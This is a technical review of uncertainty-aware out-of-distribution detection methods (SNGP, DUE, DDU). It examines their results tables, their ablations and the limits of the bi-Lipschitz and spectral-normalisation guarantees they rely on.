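Three of the four reviewers at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, recommended accepting the 2020 paper, and one recommended a clear rejection. The meta-reviewer agreed with much of the criticism and wrote that the Lipschitz bounds "seem very loose". Another objection was that images occupy only a thin, curved part of pixel space, so there is no reason to expect a distance that ignores this structure to be meaningful except between very similar images. The meta-reviewer still favoured publishing the paper because the experiments suggested that the method was powerful, even if the explanation was unsatisfactory.

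These bounds describe the worst case, and a real network may preserve distances much better. For ten blocks with $\alpha=0.9$ to shrink a distance by a factor of $10^{10}$, every block has to cancel 90% of the difference that reaches it. If a block's correction changes at right angles to that difference, the distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+0.9^2}\approx1.35$. But classification training pushes images of the same class together, so repeated shrinking in some directions is quite plausible. Unless $\alpha$ is small, the theorem does not rule out the collapse it is meant to prevent.

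In the 2022 version, Liu and colleagues say that strict preservation is impossible in practice and probably undesirable. Networks usually turn an image into a much shorter feature vector, which must lose information, and a very tight limit leaves them too little freedom to learn. They therefore aim for approximate preservation, tuning $c$ to balance preserving distances against freedom to learn. This is a reasonable engineering goal, but with $c=6$ the limits on the layers do not ensure $\alpha<1$, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover their image networks.

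Liu and colleagues also prove that a lower bound relative to surface distance implies a weaker bound relative to distance in meaning. For example, adding "not" to a sentence changes one word but can reverse its meaning. Suppose the two sentences are 1 apart in words and 20 apart in meaning. If the feature map preserves at least 0.5 times the distance in words, their features are at least 0.5 apart, which is 0.025 times their distance in meaning. This factor depends on the pair of inputs, and nothing limits how small it can be. The proof ensures that the reversed sentence does not get exactly the same features as the original, but not that its features lie farther away than those of a harmless paraphrase.

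### SNGP

The Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds spectral normalisation to a network and replaces its last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The Gaussian process is meant to make uncertainty depend on distance in feature space, and the normalisation is meant to make that distance reflect the distance between inputs.

A Gaussian process compares a new input with the training examples through a kernel, here

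$$k(h,h')=e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/2},$$

which is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones. An exact calculation would require a matrix with one row and one column per training image. For CIFAR-10 that is 2.5 billion entries, and the time to invert the matrix grows with the cube of the number of images.

Random Fourier features replace the kernel with an ordinary dot product. SNGP draws a matrix $A$ from a standard normal distribution and offsets $b$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$, then leaves both fixed. The features pass through

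$$\phi(h)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{D}}\,\cos(Ah+b),$$

where $D$ is usually 1,024. In the dot product $\phi(h)\cdot\phi(h')$, each of the $D$ terms is a product of two cosines. Averaging over the random offset leaves $\cos(a\cdot(h-h'))$, where $a$ is a row of $A$, and averaging that over the normal distribution gives exactly $e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/2}$. With 1,024 terms, the dot product is therefore close to the kernel. The logit for each class is $\phi(h)\cdot\beta$, and the output weights $\beta$ are the only part of the new layer that training has to learn.

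The Laplace approximation then estimates how uncertain those weights are. Ordinary training finds the best weights $\hat\beta$, and the approximation treats the plausible alternatives as a Gaussian distribution around them. Its width depends on how sharply the loss rises on either side. For two classes, the covariance matrix $S$ satisfies

$$S^{-1}=I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example $i$. A single pass through the data in the last epoch is enough to compute it. The variance of a new logit is $\phi(h)^\top S\,\phi(h)$.

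Suppose 100 training examples share the same features $h_0$, and the network gives each a probability of 90%. Their weights $p_i(1-p_i)$ add up to 9, and the variance at a new point works out as

$$1-\tfrac{9}{10}\,k(h,h_0)^2.$$

The variance is 0.10 at $h_0$, 0.67 at a distance of 1, 0.98 at a distance of 2 and practically 1 beyond that. So it grows with distance from the training features and levels off at the value it would have without any data. At a probability of 99.9%, the same 100 examples would have a total weight of only 0.1, and the variance at $h_0$ would be 0.91. Examples on which the network is already very confident therefore do little to lower the variance near them.

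SNGP includes the variance in its prediction by dividing the logits by $\sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\text{variance}}$ before the softmax, or before the sigmoid when there are two classes. A tunable amplitude sets the scale of the variance. With two classes and a logit of 4, the confidence is 98% at zero variance, 95% at a variance of 2 and 79% at a variance of 20. The predicted class stays the same. In an exact Gaussian process, the logit also returns to zero far from the data, which makes the class probabilities equal.

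Liu and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that SNGP's predictions approach equal probabilities as an input moves infinitely far from the training data. The proof requires a bi-Lipschitz feature map and uses the limit of the exact kernel. The actual network only approximates this behaviour because it uses random cosine features, which do not decay with distance. With 1,024 features, the similarity to a distant example keeps fluctuating around zero by about 0.03.

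### Four networks compared

SNGP adds spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process layer to a network, and Liu and colleagues also trained networks with only one of these changes. On two moons, they used 12 residual layers of 128 units and 500 training points per crescent. The network with only the Gaussian process layer was still confident far from both crescents, and its uncertainty followed the boundary between the classes. With both changes, the uncertainty looked much like that of an exact Gaussian process applied directly to the inputs.

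The larger experiments covered images, text and genetic sequences. The image network was a Wide ResNet. For text, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to assign requests to 150 services of a dialogue system, and treated requests that fit none of them as OOD. For genetic sequences, they used ten classes of bacteria as ID and 60 classes discovered later as OOD. The table gives AUROCs from the 2022 paper, averaged over ten training runs.

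| ID against OOD | Plain | Spectral normalisation only | Gaussian process only | Both (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.846 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.795 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| Dialogue requests | 0.897 | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.969 |
| Bacteria | 0.640 | 0.658 | 0.654 | 0.672 |

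On images, almost all of the improvement comes from the Gaussian process layer. Spectral normalisation alone changes the AUROC by at most 0.002. Adding it to a network with the Gaussian process layer raises the AUROC by 0.011 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where results varied by about 0.02 between runs, and makes almost no difference elsewhere. It doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy, since all four networks are about 96% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 80% on CIFAR-100.

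Spectral normalisation helps more on text and bacteria, with or without the Gaussian process layer, but preserved distances can hardly explain those gains. In BERT, Liu and colleagues normalised only one fully connected layer, which comes after the transformer blocks and has no residual connection. They judged that pretrained BERT already preserved distances and that further constraints might hurt it. The bacteria network has one convolutional layer, a pooling layer and one fully connected layer, with limits of $c=10$ and no residual blocks. The residual-block theorem therefore does not apply in either case, and the normalisation limits how much distances stretch but not how much they shrink.

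The 2020 version had reported a larger effect on images. It used a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, and a score that treats an input as unfamiliar when its logits are small overall:

$$u(x)=\frac{K}{K+\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}.$$

With CIFAR-100 as ID, adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process layer raised this measure from 0.876 to 0.923 on SVHN and from 0.746 to 0.801 on CIFAR-10. The 2022 paper reports smaller gains for the same score with AUROC as the measure, from 0.887 to 0.894 and from 0.782 to 0.784, so the choice of score does not explain the smaller gains. The change of measure might, but the set-ups also seem to differ, since the plain CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on artificially corrupted images was 73% in 2020 and 79% in 2022. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer relied on the earlier experiments in calling spectral normalisation essential for performance,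 and the later image results do not support that judgement.

The Gaussian process layer clearly improves calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between the two was 11 percentage points for both the plain network and the one with spectral normalisation alone. Adding the Gaussian process layer reduced the gap to 3 points, with or without spectral normalisation. On ImageNet, where the 2022 paper reports calibration but not OOD detection, the gap was 3.2 points for the plain network, 7.9 with spectral normalisation alone, 1.7 with the Gaussian process layer alone and 1.3 with both.

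### Distance to centroids in SNGP's features

If spectral normalisation preserved useful distances, an ordinary centroid detector should work better on the normalised features. Liu and colleagues tested one such detector, the Mahalanobis score, on all four networks, and spectral normalisation alone hardly changed its performance. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.891 for the plain network and 0.892 for the normalised one. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, it fell from 0.764 to 0.752.

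With SNGP's features, the Mahalanobis score did much worse, at 0.742 and 0.533 on the same two pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest that networks with a Gaussian process layer keep more background features, which interfere with the plain score. Results on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 support this explanation, since relative Mahalanobis distance, which cancels directions that do not separate the classes, reached 0.899 with SNGP. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN it reached only 0.712, below its 0.755 with the plain network's features. Features that suit SNGP's own output layer may therefore not suit a centroid detector.

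### Gradient penalties, augmentation and ensembles

The 2022 experiments also include a network that combines a Gaussian process layer with DUQ's gradient penalty. On CIFAR-100 against SVHN, its AUROC was 0.777, compared with 0.835 for the Gaussian process layer without a constraint and 0.846 with spectral normalisation. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the gradient penalty again gave the lowest AUROC, at 0.939, but the order of the other two was less clear. In this set-up, the main advantage of spectral normalisation over the gradient penalty is that it avoids the penalty's drop in AUROC.

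Data augmentation had a larger effect than spectral normalisation. AugMix, which trains the network on randomly altered mixtures of each image, raised SNGP's AUROC from 0.960 to 0.976 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and from 0.846 to 0.870 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN. Augmentation may help more because it trains the network to ignore specific changes that do not matter, such as a small rotation, while spectral normalisation limits the effect of all changes alike. However, augmentation requires knowing which alterations leave the label unchanged.

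SNGP did better than an ensemble of ten plain networks on far OOD images and worse on near ones. With CIFAR-100 as ID, SNGP scored 0.846 on SVHN and the ensemble scored 0.812, but on CIFAR-10 SNGP scored 0.798 and the ensemble 0.814. On dialogue requests the two were close, at 0.969 for SNGP and 0.964 for the ensemble. SNGP is much faster than the ensemble, taking 6.3 milliseconds per image in the 2020 measurements on CIFAR-10, compared with 38 for the ensemble and 3.9 for a single plain network. An ensemble of ten SNGP networks did better than a single one in most tests, which suggests that disagreement between networks provides information that distance does not.

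### How DUE differs

Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), from van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2021 paper, keeps the spectral normalisation and residual blocks but approximates the Gaussian process with inducing points instead of random features. Inducing points are a small set of learned positions in feature space that represent the whole training set, and ten are enough for CIFAR-10. DUE initialises them at the centres of clusters in the features, so it resembles a centroid detector with a Gaussian process on top.

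The difference matters most when there is a lot of training data. SNGP's output layer has only 1,024 weights per class, and enough examples can determine all of them almost exactly. The variance then shrinks everywhere, even in regions without data. DUE's inducing points leave the kernel unchanged, so the variance far from all of them stays close to its original value. Van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the data. SNGP's output layer was very uncertain in the gap with 1,000 training points, but with a million it was as certain there as among the data. DUE was uncertain in the gap in both cases.

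Liu and colleagues later ran a similar one-dimensional test with a different result. Random features closely followed an exact Gaussian process, apart from some ripples. The mean prediction of an inducing-point model depended on where the points lay and did not return to zero in the gap. Liu and colleagues used an older inducing-point method and do not claim that their own method is better in general. The two tests show that each approximation can fail, and the failure of random features depends on the amount of data relative to the number of features.

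On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, van Amersfoort and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.958 for DUE, 0.940 for SNGP, 0.932 for a plain Wide ResNet and 0.967 for an ensemble of five. DUE was slightly less accurate than the plain network, at 95.6% against 96.2%, and one pass through the training data took 107 seconds instead of 103. DUE's advantage over SNGP is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues obtained 0.960 for SNGP on the same datasets. The two groups used different uncertainty scores and limits ($c=3$ for DUE and $c=6$ for SNGP), and these details seem to matter as much as the choice of approximation.

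DUE also handles regression, which DUQ's class-by-class loss cannot. One benchmark used about 750 records from an infant health programme. The task was to predict how much each child would benefit from a treatment and to refer uncertain cases to an expert. Referring a random 10% of cases left DUE with a typical error of 0.91 on the rest, while referring the 10% with the most uncertain predictions reduced this to 0.48. For an ensemble of five networks, the same change reduced the error from 1.14 to 0.76.

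## Is a regularised feature map enough without a special output layer?

DUQ, SNGP and DUE all constrain the feature map and also replace the softmax layer with one whose output depends on distance. In 2021, Mukhoti and colleagues asked whether the second change is necessary. Their method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), keeps the softmax layer and the usual cross-entropy loss. It trains a residual network with spectral normalisation, then fits a simple density model to its features.

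DDU also makes two small changes to the network to increase its sensitivity. Where a residual network halves the image's resolution, the shortcut around the block normally reads only one pixel in each two-by-two patch, so changes to the other three cannot pass through it. DDU averages the four pixels instead. It also uses leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative values by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero.

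### One Gaussian per class

After training, DDU passes the training set through the network once and computes a centroid $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ for each class. The familiarity score of a new image is its total density under these Gaussians, weighted by the share $\pi_c$ of training images in each class:

$$q(h)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(h;\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

Up to a constant, the logarithm of each term is

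$$\log\pi_c-\tfrac12(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_c^{-1}(h-\mu_c)-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma_c.$$

The middle part is a squared Mahalanobis distance, as in the detector of Lee and colleagues, but with a separate covariance matrix for each class. Summing over the classes instead of using only the nearest one makes little difference, since a second, equally close class raises the log density by only $\log 2\approx0.69$.

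The determinant, which lowers the density of classes with widely spread features, matters more. Suppose one class has a standard deviation 10% larger than another in each of 640 directions, the number of features in the Wide ResNet that Mukhoti and colleagues used. The determinant lowers its log density by $640\times\log1.1\approx61$ relative to the other class, while the distance term varies by only about 18 among ordinary members of a Gaussian class. An ordinary image from the more widely spread class can therefore have a lower density than an OOD image near the other class.

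Mukhoti and colleagues compared the two kinds of covariance matrix in the 2023 version of their paper. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. ImageNet-O contains images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because a ResNet-50 labelled them confidently.

| ID against OOD | Shared covariance | Covariance per class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.829 | 0.913 |
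| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 0.825 | 0.911 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.925 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 0.689 | 0.831 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O (ResNet-50) | 0.617 | 0.713 |

Separate matrices help a lot on every pair except the two with SVHN, where the older score is better. The size of the advantage may depend on the implementation, because Liu and colleagues obtained 0.891 with a shared matrix on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

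Using a separate covariance matrix for each class also brings back a problem that a shared matrix reduces. CIFAR-100 has too few images per class for the separate matrices to be invertible. In a space of 640 features, each class has at least 141 directions in which its training images do not vary. AWS Fortuna's *Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.ddu* adds a small amount of jitter to the covariances until the densities become valid numbers. The jitter then determines how heavily the score penalises deviations in those directions. New ID images deviate in these directions but training images do not, so a threshold taken from training densities, as Mukhoti and colleagues suggest, can reject too many ID images. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the class matrices together contain about 4.2 billion numbers, which take up 17 gigabytes in single precision.

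### Separating unfamiliar from ambiguous inputs

DDU uses density only to decide whether an image is familiar. If it is, the entropy of the softmax probabilities,

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

measures how ambiguous it is between the classes. With two classes, probabilities of 50% each give an entropy of 0.69, and probabilities of 99% and 1% give 0.06. If the density is low, DDU flags the image as OOD and disregards the softmax output.

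To test this division of labour, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST. Half of its 120,000 training images are ordinary MNIST digits, and half are ambiguous digits, which they made by blending the internal representations of two digits in a generative network and decoding the result. Each ambiguous image appears with several plausible labels. The OOD images come from FashionMNIST. The table gives AUROCs for LeNet and the larger VGG-16, which have no residual connections, and for a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation.

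| Network | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18, normalised | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Entropy does about equally badly on all three networks because ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing can both have high entropy. Density separates clothing from digits almost perfectly on the ResNet-18, but it gives similar values to clear and ambiguous digits, so it can't tell them apart.

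Ambiguous digits probably have high density here because the training set contains many of them. If two classes are centred at 0 and 10 on a line, each with a standard deviation of 1, an ambiguous image at 5 is five standard deviations from both. If half of each class's training images instead lie around 5, the first class has a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.7, so the same image is less than one standard deviation from that mean. In a dataset without ambiguous training images, DDU could still wrongly flag an ambiguous image as unfamiliar.

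A Gaussian model can also classify, by choosing the class with the largest term in the sum, but it does not give good probabilities. On CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues found it almost as accurate as the softmax layer (95.9% against 96.0%), but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 4.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for softmax. They attribute this to a mismatch of objectives, since good class probabilities require fitting the labels given the features, good densities require fitting the features themselves, and a single Gaussian per class usually cannot be the best at both.

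They also prove that if an ensemble's averaged prediction has the same entropy for two inputs, some members must give lower softmax entropy to the input that causes more disagreement. This follows because the entropy of the averaged prediction equals the members' average entropy plus their mutual information, which measures disagreement. Suppose one network gives an OOD image 99% "cat" and another gives it 99% "dog". The average is 50% each, with an entropy of 0.69, although each network's own entropy is only 0.06. For an ambiguous image, both networks may give each class 50%, which produces the same average with no disagreement. Either network alone is then more confident about the OOD image than about the ambiguous one. The result does not establish how often this happens, and softmax entropy is still a useful OOD detector on datasets with few ambiguous images.

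The distinction matters in active learning, where a model repeatedly chooses which images a person will label next. Mukhoti and colleagues used a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When they chose images by low density, the network reached 70% accuracy with 240 labelled images. When they chose by softmax entropy, accuracy never rose above about 50%, because ambiguous images have high entropy but are of little use for training. SNGP, DUQ and the density of a VGG-16 also did much worse than DDU.

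A further check is less convincing. Epistemic uncertainty should usually fall as training data grows. Consistent with this, the average log density of Dirty-MNIST test images rose from about $-3\times10^{14}$ to −1,279 when the training subset grew from 1% to 10%. But 1% is only about 120 images per class, too few to estimate a covariance matrix for the 512 features of a ResNet-18, so much of the rise may come from better-conditioned covariance estimates.

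### DUQ, SNGP, DDU and ensembles side by side

Mukhoti and colleagues trained all the methods on the same Wide ResNet architecture. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 25 runs. DUQ did not converge on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
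| DUQ | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| DDU | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| Five networks, averaged entropy | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.830 |
| Five networks, disagreement | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 | 0.770 | 0.828 |

DDU has the highest AUROC of the single-network methods on every pair and roughly matches the ensemble, except on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, where it does much better. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 96.0%, the same as the plain softmax network's. In 2022, Liu and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.960 for SNGP on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and using that figure would halve DDU's lead over SNGP. DDU's advantage also varies with the network. On the same pair with a ResNet-50, DDU scored 0.948 and softmax entropy scored 0.938.

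Mukhoti and colleagues tested the need for a special output layer more directly by holding the features fixed. They fitted DDU's Gaussian class densities to the features of a trained SNGP network and compared the resulting uncertainty with SNGP's own. The densities raised AUROC from 0.940 to 0.965 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and improved it slightly on three other pairs, but lowered it from 0.911 to 0.900 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. So the densities usually did at least as well as SNGP's Gaussian process layer, even on features trained for that layer. They did better still on features from ordinary softmax training.

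The 2021 version of the DDU paper reported that DDU separated ImageNet from ImageNet-O with an AUROC of 0.594 using a ResNet-50 and 0.517 using a VGG-16, where chance is 0.5. Softmax entropy scored 0.507 and 0.505. The 2023 version revised DDU's scores to 0.713 and 0.543. In both versions, DDU scored higher than a three-network ensemble with ResNet-50 but lower with VGG-16. Softmax entropy does badly partly because of how ImageNet-O's creators selected the images.

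Mukhoti and colleagues also applied DDU to semantic segmentation, treating each pixel as a separate example and using one Gaussian per class for the whole image. On Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday scenes, a forward pass with DDU took 264 milliseconds, compared with 876 for an ensemble of three. DDU's uncertainty was also better at identifying wrongly labelled pixels.

### Which part of DDU brings the gain?

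DDU uses a different score from a plain softmax classifier and adds spectral normalisation. Mukhoti and colleagues also credit the residual connections that a Wide ResNet already has. Their ablations train a Wide ResNet and a VGG-16, each with and without spectral normalisation, and apply both scores to every network.

| Network and score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100, SVHN | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet |
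|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, entropy | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.774 | 0.815 |
| Wide ResNet, density | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.906 | 0.875 | 0.781 |
| Normalised Wide ResNet, entropy | 0.941 | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.854 | 0.826 |
| Normalised Wide ResNet, density | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.875 | 0.831 |
| VGG-16, entropy | 0.858 | 0.825 | 0.831 | 0.767 | 0.764 |
| VGG-16, density | 0.893 | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.757 | 0.743 |
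| Normalised VGG-16, entropy | 0.875 | 0.827 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.766 |
| Normalised VGG-16, density | 0.896 | 0.864 | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.741 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID, the density score accounts for most of the gain on the two nearer datasets, adding 0.016 on CIFAR-100 and 0.022 on Tiny ImageNet. Spectral normalisation then adds about 0.005. On SVHN, the density score and normalisation contribute about equally, although normalisation helps only when the detector uses density. This would be expected if normalisation improved distances between features, but Liu and colleagues saw no such improvement when they computed Mahalanobis distance on a normalised network.

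The pattern changes when CIFAR-100 is the ID dataset. Density alone raises the AUROC on SVHN by 0.10, and normalisation adds no further gain. On Tiny ImageNet, density alone makes detection worse, but adding normalisation more than reverses the drop. Normalisation also raises the AUROC of softmax entropy on SVHN from 0.774 to 0.854. Entropy does not measure distance to the training data, so normalisation must affect training in some way other than preserving distances for the detector. The residual-block theorem would not guarantee preserved distances here anyway, because DDU's usual limit of 3 per layer is too loose.

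Mukhoti and colleagues call the difference in density scores between Wide ResNets with and without spectral normalisation minimal, and infer that residual connections may matter more. But a small effect of normalisation does not show that residual connections produce the rest of the gain, and the ablations include no Wide ResNet without them. Mukhoti and colleagues also note that density works much better on the normalised Wide ResNet than on the plain VGG-16, and take this as evidence that the feature map must be smooth and sensitive. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of spectral normalisation or residual connections, because the networks differ in both, as well as in depth, width and accuracy (96.0% against 93.6% on CIFAR-10, and 80% against 73% on CIFAR-100). On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the VGG-16 scores about 0.09 lower even when both networks use softmax entropy.

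The effect of normalisation can only be measured by comparing models with the same architecture, and in the VGG-16 it changes the density score's AUROC by at most 0.004. Density still beats entropy on the VGG-16 in all three CIFAR-10 tests, and by more than it does on the unnormalised Wide ResNet. This contradicts the claim by Mukhoti and colleagues that density is useful only with a smooth and sensitive feature map. They also tested a small network on two moons and found that density failed without residual connections, but a clear failure in two dimensions is little evidence of how much the connections matter for images. None of these ablations separately tests the averaged shortcuts or the leaky ReLU units.

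*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also notes that spectral normalisation can improve detection by changing the features, which makes it hard to tell how much the density model contributes. The paper therefore fits its density model to features from a network without spectral normalisation.

*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) adds spectral normalisation, then a residual connection, while keeping the rest of the architecture fixed. The networks learn five CIFAR-10 classes, with SVHN as the far-OOD dataset. Together, the two changes raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.544 to 0.628 when the score was disagreement between several last layers. A score that uses no labels stayed below chance on SVHN, and the paper concludes that feature quality matters more for that score than limits on stretching. So the same constraints can help one score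 and leave another unusable, although neither of these scores is DDU's class density.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) measures distance preservation by comparing input and feature distances for 20,000 random pairs. Spectral normalisation improved preservation in ensembles and in networks that estimate uncertainty with dropout, but their uncertainty estimates tracked the model's true excess error no better than before. Both methods estimate uncertainty from disagreement among predictions, so the result does not rule out a benefit for distance-based scores.

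*The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) tests DDU on networks that classify imagined movements from recordings of brain activity. Extending spectral normalisation from one late convolutional layer to all the previously unconstrained ones did not significantly change how well DDU detected out-of-distribution inputs. Both versions included some normalisation, so the test doesn't show whether DDU would have done as well with none.

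## Can a network that shrinks its input preserve distances at all?

The residual-block guarantee behind SNGP, DUE and DDU requires each block's output to have as many dimensions as its input, a condition Liu and colleagues state in their 2022 theorem. Image networks do not meet it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the Wide ResNet that all three methods use turns it into 640 features. Smith, Huang and colleagues proved in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) that no map from a space to one with fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz.

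### The dimension theorem

A bi-Lipschitz map is continuous because of its upper bound and one-to-one because of its lower bound, which forces different inputs to have different features. A theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer proved in 1911 implies that no continuous map into a lower-dimensional space is one-to-one. The lower bound must therefore fail for some pairs of inputs, whatever the architecture or training. Restricting pixels to values between 0 and 1 does not help, because the result holds on any open region of the input space. Smith and colleagues present this as a known mathematical result that work on these detectors had overlooked.

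The linear map $h(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2$ loses some differences between its inputs. Its Jacobian, $(1\;\;1)$, sends the direction $(1,-1)$ to zero, so the inputs (0, 0) and (1000, −1000) get the same feature. The directions that a Jacobian sends to zero form its null space. A Jacobian that maps 3,072 dimensions to 640 has a null space of at least 2,432 dimensions.

In a nonlinear network the null space changes from point to point, so one long step in a fixed direction may change the features, but many short steps that each follow the null space at the current point hardly change them. For example, take $h(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+x_2^2$ and start at (1, 0). A step of length $\epsilon$ at right angles to the gradient raises $h$ by exactly $\epsilon^2$. A hundred steps of 0.01 therefore change $h$ by 0.01, and a thousand steps of 0.001 change it by only 0.001. Both paths have length 1 and end about 0.96 from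 the start, so shorter steps can make the change in $h$ as small as desired while the start and end points stay far apart.

The theorem does not show that any two real photographs collapse, since most arrays of 3,072 numbers look like noise. A map to fewer dimensions can preserve distances well on a restricted set of inputs. If all inputs lie on the line $x_2=x_1$, the map $x_1+x_2$ stretches every distance by $\sqrt2$. Liu and colleagues also cite work on random projections, which can approximately preserve distances while greatly reducing dimension. A random linear map to 640 dimensions will very probably keep the distances between the 60,000 images of CIFAR-10 roughly intact. But that guarantee covers only a finite set of points chosen before the map, and a trained feature map is not random. A detector depends on which differences the trained network loses.

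### Limits above 1 and batch normalisation

Even without downsampling, the guarantee fails at the spectral limits of 3 to 6 that DUE, DDU and SNGP use for images, because a residual block's correction can then cancel its input completely. A looser limit improved accuracy in Smith and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, from 94.5% with a limit of 0.9 to 95.8% with a limit of 3. Accuracy was 95.5% with no spectral normalisation.

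Batch normalisation can break the guarantee even when the Lipschitz constants of the convolutions are strictly limited. A correction with two convolutions limited to 0.95 could stretch a distance by a factor of about 130 if each were followed by a batch normalisation layer with the largest Lipschitz constant that van Amersfoort and colleagues measured. Smith and colleagues tried to keep the constants of these layers below 1 but found the networks difficult to train, so they moved batch normalisation from the corrections to between the blocks. There it still rescales distances but can't make a correction cancel its input.

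Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that normalization can magnify differences between inputs exponentially with depth. Their networks have no nonlinear units, and every weight matrix is orthogonal, so it leaves all distances unchanged. The growth comes from normalization, which divides small features by their own size. For example, if a feature has values (0.1, 0) on one batch of two images and (0.1, 0.01) on a slightly different batch, dividing each pair by its length gives (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.0995). The gap becomes about ten times as large, and with suitable weights it keeps growing from layer to layer.

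This is a worst case. When Soleymani and colleagues tried random pairs of nearby inputs, the gap hardly grew with depth. The theorem also treats a whole batch as one input, because during training each image's normalisation depends on the other images in the batch. A deployed detector normally uses fixed statistics from training, so the exponential result does not apply to it directly.

Soleymani and colleagues also added noise to CIFAR-10 images and tested a trained ResNet-56 on them. Noise that introduced new patterns of rows and columns reduced accuracy and confidence much more than equally strong noise that only rescaled patterns already in the image. The proof predicts such a difference, but every network in these experiments used batch normalisation, so the comparison does not establish how much of the effect is due to batch normalisation.

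### Which differences survive downsampling?

Smith and colleagues proposed another explanation for why these detectors work, based on spatial frequency, which is how often a pattern repeats across an image. Broad areas of light and dark have low frequencies, and fine texture has high ones. Networks commonly reduce resolution with a strided convolution, which gives the same result as an ordinary convolution followed by discarding pixels at regular intervals.

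If a row of 32 pixels alternates between white (1) and black (0), keeping every second pixel, starting with the first, leaves 16 white ones. A plain white row gives the same result, although the two original rows are a distance of 4 apart. The stripes are lost because they have 16 cycles and a row of 16 pixels can represent at most 8. Blurring the row first would turn the stripes into uniform grey, which still loses them but prevents them from turning into a false coarse pattern. Patterns of fewer than 8 cycles survive when pixels are discarded, so two images that differ in those patterns remain distinguishable.

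To extend this to a whole network, Smith and colleagues need residual blocks to preserve low-frequency differences. Let $H$ be a filter that removes all frequencies too high for the final feature map. Their theorem gives, for a block $f(x)=x+g(x)$,

$$\|Hf(x)-Hf(x')\|\ge(1-L)\,\|Hx-Hx'\|,\qquad L<1.$$

It requires the correction $g$ to have a Lipschitz constant below 1. The difference between the two inputs must also have more of its content in the low-frequency band than in any other band of the same width.

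Smith and colleagues trace the difference through the correction. A convolution with a small enough norm shrinks every frequency. ReLU multiplies the image by a mask of ones and zeros, which moves content between frequencies. They reason that if the low band starts with the most content, this mixing can only reduce that band's content. The correction then changes too little at low frequencies to cancel the original difference.

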